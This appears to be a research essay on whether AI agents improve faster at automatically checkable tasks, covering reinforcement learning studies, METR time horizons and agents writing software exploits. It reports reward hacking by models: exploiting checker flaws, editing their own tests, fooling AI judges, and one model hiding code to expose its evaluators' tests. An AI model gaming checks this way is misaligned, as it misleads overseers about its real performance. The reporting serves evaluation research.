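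In the cleanest experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) controlled what the models had seen beforehand by training small ones from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range improved pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. Training on problems far too hard for the models produced no such gain. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment had also shown that models need some initial success on a task for reinforcement learning to help.

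Reinforcement learning may have more room to add new abilities on tasks with many steps, since pretraining text contains few records of agents at work. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching documents. After three rounds of training, the agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show that the ability is new, though, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds to match the trained models.

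Most plausibly, RLVR mainly raises the success rate on tasks that pretraining covered well, and adds some ability on tasks just beyond those. The higher success rate alone is enough to support the claim that agents master checkable tasks first, because an agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts instead of 1% can do work that nobody would have given it before.

But what a model can learn from an oracle also depends on its earlier training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of the same model from different stages of its early training. Both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems. After identical reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one version reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. A model's current score can therefore be a poor predictor of what it could soon learn from an oracle. *Understanding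 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of chess models, also found that extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did.

### Gains from random rewards

Training with random rewards can improve a model's score, which suggests that not all of the improvement comes from learning from the oracle. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from random rewards.

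Shao and colleagues think clipping reinforces the model's existing habits. Qwen often reasons in computer code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers that use code from 65% to over 90%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of that work, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

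Memorised test problems cannot explain all of the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found such gains on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have brought out a skill that the model already had but seldom used.

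A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something from the oracle, unless the researchers also show that random rewards don't raise the score. This problem affects much of the literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. But the oracle still matters. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, versions of the model from late in pretraining improved with correct rewards and hardly at all with random ones.

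### Transfer to other tasks

Karpathy argues that AI models can improve at tasks developers cannot verify only through generalisation, or through weaker methods such as imitation. The more widely skill in mathematics and code generalises, the weaker the claim that models improve faster at checkable tasks.

DeepSeek's paper includes a useful test, because the company measured its model just before and just after a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with checkable answers:

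| Benchmark | Scored by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Answer key | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Tests | 1534 rating | 1687 rating |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | Answer key | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | Program | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | AI judge | 50.1% | 55.8% |
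| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | AI judge | 77.0% | 73.2% |

The model improved on exam questions in many subjects but on little else. It did not improve on IF-Eval, even though a program can check whether an answer follows an instruction such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Presumably DeepSeek had not trained it on such instructions at that stage. A task being checkable helps only if a developer uses the check in training, or if skill carries over from a similar task.

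*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared over 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Some carried their gains over to other kinds of task and others did not, so models that look equally good at mathematics can differ widely on other tasks. In the paper's controlled experiments, gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred well, but training a model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its general abilities.

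Transfer also depends on the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems from a familiar setting and an unfamiliar one. When simple examples from the unfamiliar setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the models failed to learn that setting. At 1%, they learned to solve even its hardest problems.

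Poor rewards can harm a model's performance beyond the task it is trained on. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model using rewards from an unreliable mathematics checker. The model's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

These results suggest that gains from training transfer partially to other tasks, and most strongly to tasks that require similar reasoning. They are weak evidence about the largest current systems, because the models in published training studies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters.

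### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers can also use rubric rewards to train models on tasks that no simple program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion in a rubric a weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that gives this advice in plain words but names no cause would earn 7 out of 10. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it.

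Gains from AI judges can look as large as gains from RLVR. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek added rewards from a model trained to predict which answers an AI judge would prefer. AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%, while AIME rose by less than two points. But AI judges also score AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so a model that had only learned to produce answers that such judges score highly would do well on both. DeepSeek found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them for only 400 steps, compared with the 10,400 steps for which R1-Zero trained on program-checked answers.

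Training needs an accurate judge. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than when it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, on medical questions, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. Among the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

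A stronger judge avoided that decline, but other judges who saw the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to meet the rubric's criteria, which left out much of what makes an answer good. Better judges cannot fix this without a better rubric. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without them.

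*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used program checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two did better than either kind of reward alone, so rubrics can add to RLVR even if they cannot replace it.

Developers have also tried training without an outside check, by treating the model's most common answer as correct. This can work on a small set of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. On larger training sets, however, every reward of this kind in one study eventually caused the model to collapse, usually within about 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

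A little real checking prevents most of this damage. Providing correct answers for a well-chosen 20% of the problems stopped the collapse, but providing them for a random 20% did not. Using Lean to confirm the most common answer worked about as well as using the answer key. Developers may therefore be able to train on tasks where they can check only a sample, if they choose the sample well.

### Reward hacking

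Imperfect oracles do less harm than the share of wrong rewards suggests, as long as their errors are random. Even if most rewarded answers are wrong, a correct answer is rewarded every time, while a wrong one may be rewarded only one time in ten. Comparing answers within the group therefore still favours correct ones on average. The wrongly rewarded answers also contain many different mistakes, so no single mistake is reinforced much.

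Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which random verifier errors multiply the speed of learning by J = 1 − f − m, where f is the share of wrong answers accepted and m is the share of right answers rejected. With f = 10% and m = 5%, the model learns 85% as fast. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. This is weaker evidence that training tolerates errors than it appears, because Qwen also improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, and a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

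Checker errors are far more harmful when the model can learn to cause them. Egashira and colleagues built an arithmetic checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with a sound checker solved 85.6% of the problems, while one trained with the faulty checker solved 0.6%. Every answer containing the word earned a reward, so each update made the word more common. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

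Real AI judges have similar flaws. Some approve an answer consisting of a single colon. Li and colleagues trained a model against a judge ten times, and in five runs the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. If an agent can edit its own tests, it may learn to do that instead of the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up hacking on 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the programming problems.

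Measured rates of reward hacking among finished models vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tasks with shortcuts available. Two Claude models from 2025 took none, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took them 13.9% of the time, the highest rate. This is consistent with pure RLVR encouraging hacking, but one model is not much evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) found much higher rates on tasks where agents try to improve a numerical score. Agents hacked in roughly 70% to 84% of cases when writing fast code for graphics processors, and in 44% of cases on a set of optimisation problems. The gap between measured and real performance widened as the agents took more steps.

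Models can keep exploiting a loophole once they discover it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play a series of text games with a planted loophole. Two of the five models never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading models tend to obtain the answer on hard programming tasks rather than work it out, and that some exploit the environment even after recognising that they are in a benchmark.

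Developers can often close the loopholes cheaply. In one set of agent tasks, stricter graders cut reward hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success. An automated process repaired 9 of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60. Such repairs work best where success leaves evidence that is hard to fake. Heelan's exploit check relies on such evidence, so training on exploits should produce less reward hacking than training on essays scored by an AI judge.

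## Measured trends: time horizons across domains

Published training experiments rarely use the largest models, so evidence about those models has to come from measuring what they can do and how quickly that changes. Time horizons measure an AI's ability by how long its tasks take humans, so they can be compared across very different kinds of work. If AI is better at checkable tasks, its horizons should be longer on them, and if it is also improving faster at them, those horizons should double more often.

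### From test results to a time horizon

METR's main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate a horizon in five steps:

1. They pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean).
2. They run an AI agent on each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
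3. They look for reward hacking and rescore any attempts that cheated.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. They find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve is logistic. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β was about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or 1.8. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

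The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

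Human completion times are an imperfect measure. METR's professionals don't know the code when they start a task, so someone who already worked on the project would be faster. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is much better established than the length of the horizons.

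METR designed its tasks so that a program could score them. Its main trend therefore measures progress only on automatically checkable work. To test whether AI masters such work first, we need to compare that trend with progress on work that a program can't score.

### The 2025 comparison

METR attempted a wider comparison in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It estimated how long people needed for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then used published AI scores to calculate time horizons. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score.

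| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The claim about level does not easily explain the gap between software and computer use. The two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, have automatic checks and tasks that can restart from the same state, just as coding benchmarks do, so something other than the check must have made computer use so much harder. OSWorld found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined, but agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's structure directly.

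Self-driving fits the claim better. It improved by only 0.6 doublings a year, and a car that makes a mistake on a public road cannot try again. It was also the only domain that METR measured from real use rather than a benchmark. But Tesla's software differs from a language model in so many other ways, including the hardware it has to run on, that its slow progress is weak evidence about the effect of checking.

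The method failed for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On that trend, its success rate would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video may concern only a few moments of it, so the trend doesn't show that the model could do 1,000 minutes of human work. METR left these benchmarks out of its main comparison. METR also found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance coding jobs, the price of a job failed to predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

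METR concluded that even in domains where AI could at the time replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. It had little evidence about whether the slowest domains would catch up, because computer use was the only domain with a short horizon.

### Software and cyber since 2025

On software, the forecast has held up. The best models had horizons of about 100 minutes in spring 2025, and doubling every four months would have raised that to about nine hours by February 2026. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

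Progress has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers trained these models heavily on mathematics and code with automatic checks, so the timing supports the claim about pace. But Epoch AI's benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics and programming, and its researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

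METR has since run short of tasks that the best models cannot do. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated attempts in which the model cheated. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it.

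Cyber horizons have followed a similar course. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. Its researchers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They report 80% horizons and limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that they can compare models over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

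In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot measure how well the models would do on longer ones.

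AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks. We would expect similar rates if ease of checking determined how fast agents improve, since a program can check both kinds of task, but also if every ability were improving at the same rate.

### Turning a gap into a delay

If two horizons differ by some ratio and both double equally often, the lagging domain will reach the leading domain's current level after

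lag = log₂(ratio) × doubling time.

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling the lag is about 23 months. This is how METR could describe computer use as about two years behind software. The same gap takes far longer to close at other rates:

| Ratio | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 17 months | 30 months | 86 months |
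| 50 | 23 months | 40 months | 113 months |
| 100 | 27 months | 47 months | 133 months |

METR's figures for computer use date from March 2025, so by this formula, computer use should reach the time horizon that software tasks had then in about February 2027. That date is still slightly ahead, but by December 2026 the computer-use horizon should be about 75 minutes, up from about two minutes in March 2025. Testing this would require computer-use tasks that take a person an hour or more. A near-perfect score on short tasks would show that agents can click reliably, but not that they can complete long tasks.

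A task's difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. If computer use behaves the same way, its horizon might rise quickly to half an hour and then slow down, and the formula would be wrong about both stages.

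The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. At the three rates Greenblatt reported, a 50-fold gap would mean a lag of 39 months at the historical rate, 34 at the 2024 rate and 25 at the 2025 rate. An error in the ratio matters less. If horizons double every four months, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 changes the lag by about five months. Comparing one domain's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon is a worse mistake, because it adds about nine months to the lag even if the AI is equally good at both.

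The most serious failure comes when one domain improves more slowly, as the claim about pace predicts. Suppose horizons double every four months on checkable work and every eight months on other work. The ratio between them then doubles every eight months. If horizons on checkable work start out 20 times longer, other work would take almost three years to reach checkable work's current level, and the gap by then would be 400-fold.

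### Software that agents can check for themselves

The estimate of a 20-fold gap comes from a post that Greenblatt published with Redwood Research in April 2026. The easily checked tasks in his comparison need only ideas already on the internet. On these, he thought publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years by March, if they could spend about as much as a human would cost. He had previously expected a gap of about fourfold and now considers one well over 100-fold plausible.

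His range is wide enough to allow for that. With a METR horizon of 12 hours, a working month of about 170 hours is 14 times as long, and three working years are about 500 times as long, so a 20-fold gap is near the bottom of his range.

Greenblatt relied partly on published demonstrations, such as a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and partly on his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He spent one to two hours writing guidance for each, much of which he could reuse. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program rivalled a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to tidy up.

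This is an informed impression from a few projects that Greenblatt chose not to identify, so others cannot repeat the comparison. It also applies only to 50% success. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter and expected it to be hours or days even at the end of 2026.

A program also scores METR's tasks, so developers could train on similar tasks just as easily. But an agent working on METR's tasks often cannot tell whether its work will pass. If checkability explains the gap, that fits Greenblatt's ranking of the ways checks help, which puts run-time search first.

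An agent that can find and fix all its own mistakes has no natural limit on the length of tasks it can complete. Greenblatt thinks agents are approaching this point on easily checked software, which would make each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. Other work might reach it later, since noticing mistakes without a test takes more skill. The gap between the two horizons would then widen quickly and later close quickly, and the lag formula would overestimate the delay.

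### Research work and judgment

Greenblatt also estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he thought this gap was not growing quickly. OpenAI has since published figures on its researchers' work in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

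METR's curve can convert these percentages into rough horizons. With β at 0.6, which fits the difference between the two groups of tasks reasonably well, the 50% horizon was about 40 minutes in March and two and a half hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. This gap in level is larger than Greenblatt's estimate, although the comparison involves models from different companies.

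The pace of improvement supports the claim much less. A rise from 40 minutes to two and a half hours in seven months means doubling about every four months, as fast as METR's software trend. However, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers may have learned which tasks to give the agents. The figures therefore don't prove that agents are improving as fast on messy work as on benchmarks, but they show no sign that progress on it has stalled.

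*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same OpenAI data and similar Google figures. Naam compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with METR-style horizons for the same models, which he extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

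Part of Naam's gap may come from requiring 80% success, since some real tasks may be impossible, as critics of his post pointed out. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks cannot succeed, because the instructions are wrong or the experiment was never going to work. An agent would then need to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be five times shorter and the 50% horizon would shrink by only a third, even though the agent's ability was the same. METR removes such tasks from its suite where it can, but an employer cannot. Naam's figures are a fair warning to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but they overstate how far its skill falls short.

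OpenAI's results also don't closely match how easy tasks are to check. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. Inference code has tests and measurable speed, so a simple version of the claim would predict a higher success rate on the coding tasks. But those tasks may have been longer, and testing this kind of code at full scale takes a lot of computing power, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

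Many of the remaining complaints concern judgment. In Greenblatt's projects, agents often made poor choices or mistook bad results for good ones. He suggests that judgment improves slowly because, outside the areas where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, it comes mainly from pre-training, which may progress two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If horizons that depend on judgment doubled every 8 to 12 months, a 20-fold gap would mean a lag of roughly three to four years.

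METR's latest tests support him in part. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's measurements in November to longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to judge. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above the bar on the design task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These ratings are too coarse to calculate a doubling time from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

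In April, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts. Comments from OpenAI researchers, summarised by The Rundown AI, suggest the gap in judgment may close sooner. The researchers still criticised agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas they had examined behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had no confidence of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

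### Other explanations for the gaps

Several things besides an automatic check could make AI better at software than at other work.

Greenblatt's category of easy software tasks also selects for abundant training text, because he counts only tasks that need no ideas beyond those on the internet. He also tried a research task that was easy and cheap to verify but required improving something that people had already optimised well. The agents made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress on it, compared with at least three months' worth on the software projects. Both kinds of task were cheap to check, so the need for new ideas probably made at least a tenfold difference. The solutions to some of his demonstration tasks were not on the internet, so the agents could not have copied them, but they could still draw on what people have written about building such programs.

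The amount of training text available could also explain the gap between software and computer use, which automatic checkability cannot explain. The internet contains vast amounts of code but few records of people moving a mouse and explaining what they are doing.

Commercial interest is a weaker explanation. AI companies have a reason to train on coding because it earns them a lot of money, but car makers also had strong commercial reasons to improve self-driving, and progress there was slow. AI companies also have strong reasons to automate their own research. OpenAI valued its typical researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, yet the agents failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Commercial interest probably determines which checkable tasks developers train on first, but it cannot by itself make up for the lack of an automatic check.

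The effect of how easily a task divides into parts is harder to separate from the effect of checking. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A large piece of software lies between that and a task that can't be divided. Much of it consists of separate features that an agent can add one at a time, so a project that would take a person a year may contain few steps harder than a day's work. Greenblatt reports that software with many parts running at once, or with difficult algorithms, is substantially harder to build this way. Some of his 20-fold gap therefore reflects divisibility. But divisibility helps much less without checks, because mistakes in one part then spread to the others. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give agents the same divisible project with and without the ability to run tests.

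A single general ability might also drive progress on all tasks. This would explain why horizons for software, cyber and perhaps OpenAI's research tasks have all doubled about every four months despite starting at different levels. It wouldn't explain the different levels, which is why Naam's extrapolation from a general score was so far from the companies' internal results. Both ideas can be true if general ability determines how fast all horizons grow, while automatic checks, training text and divisibility raise the starting level for some tasks. AI would then be better at checkable tasks without improving faster at them, and the lag formula would work well.

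The available benchmarks cannot show whether AI agents master automatically checkable tasks first, because nearly all of them are cheap to run and score. METR gave this as a reason to expect the benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and easier for developers to improve on with reinforcement learning. It also thought researchers might choose subjects where they expect progress soon, which would make progress look faster than it is. Similar doubling times across these benchmarks therefore show only that agents improve at similar rates on checkable tasks. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, do not depend mainly on skills that METR's nine benchmarks tested.

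Testing agents on work that can't be checked automatically usually means paying people to judge the results, as in the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. Each new model needs another round of judging, so these tests tend to be small and infrequent. It therefore takes longer to detect the difference in doubling times that the claim predicts for this kind of work.

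## Observation: AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in software

Writing exploits is valuable work with an unusually good automatic check, so it is a natural test of what agents can do when checking is easy. Researchers can also test agents on real programs, including some with previously unknown flaws.

The check is good because a secure system has definite rules about what outsiders cannot do. A web server might let visitors read its pages but not the private files on the same machine. To test whether an agent can break that rule, a researcher writes a long random string into a private file and asks the agent for it. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so an agent that returns the right one has almost certainly read the file, and the researcher can tell this without understanding how the agent did it.

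The comparison takes a fraction of a second, and the agent can practise on a private copy of the software, restarting it after each failure. Exploits also tend to gain control in stages, from triggering a small error to running any program the attacker likes. The agent can test each stage before starting the next, and these intermediate checks matter a lot in long tasks.

### Heelan's experiment

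In January 2026, Heelan tested whether two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, could exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. An agent built on Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, which was not publicly known, so the models had no published exploit to copy. Heelan set six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file.

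GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most successes took less than an hour, and a run that used the full allowance of 30 million tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan had turned on several layers of protection and removed every function that QuickJS normally uses to access files. GPT-5.2 did this in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150.

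Heelan cautioned that the results don't prove that the models could exploit a major browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. He also noted that the agents found no new general way to defeat any of the protections. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, but combined them in new ways. He could find no written record of the solution to the hardest scenario, though he suspected that some professionals already knew it.

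As the scenarios got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan's budget ran out before the models stopped making progress. He urged AI companies to use billions of tokens on hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero.

### CyberGym and ExploitGym

Two large benchmarks separate triggering a flaw from exploiting it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests triggering, the easier task, on 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. A program then runs the input on the versions of the software from before and after the developers fixed the flaw. The input passes if it sets off a sanitizer in the old version but not in the new one. The run on the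 new version excludes inputs that trigger some other flaw.

Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. The best models in the paper succeeded on about 20% of the tasks. Models specially trained for software engineering succeeded on at most 2%, so training on one kind of checkable programming task had not carried over to a related one.

Scores then rose quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released to approved defenders in June 2026, and 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. Epoch AI found that scores on several older cyber benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they could hide large differences between models.

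*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on the harder job of exploiting a flaw. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. To prove success, it must return a secret string that only such code could read. An AI judge then checks from the record of the attempt whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

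The second check made a large difference:

| Model | Secret returned | Assigned flaw used | Still worked with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 broke in 90 times by a route the researchers had not intended. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for a new one. These break-ins are false accepts if the task is to find out how dangerous one particular flaw is, but they are successes for an attacker.

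The last column suggests that defences still matter. Standard protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's, though the researchers reran only the tasks that each model had already solved without those protections.

ExploitGym also shows that extra search can help a stronger model much more than a weaker one. In a separate trial that gave both models the same check and a longer time limit, Mythos Preview had 127 successful exploits after two hours and 204 after six, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16.

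GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $260 per successful exploit once failed attempts are included. The cost per successful exploit was about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. These figures are from the main tests, which ran with the models' safeguards off. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In May, Mythos Preview had succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5%. Company tests may allow more than two hours per task, so part of the rise could come from longer runs.

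Results on another benchmark, ExploitBench, suggest that easy checking does not fully explain these scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a new version, labelled June–August 2026. On that version, noze reports a score of 39.0%. The newer tasks may also be harder in other ways, but they are similarly checkable, so the model's higher score on the original version probably owed a good deal to published material about the older flaws.

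### Fake exploits that pass

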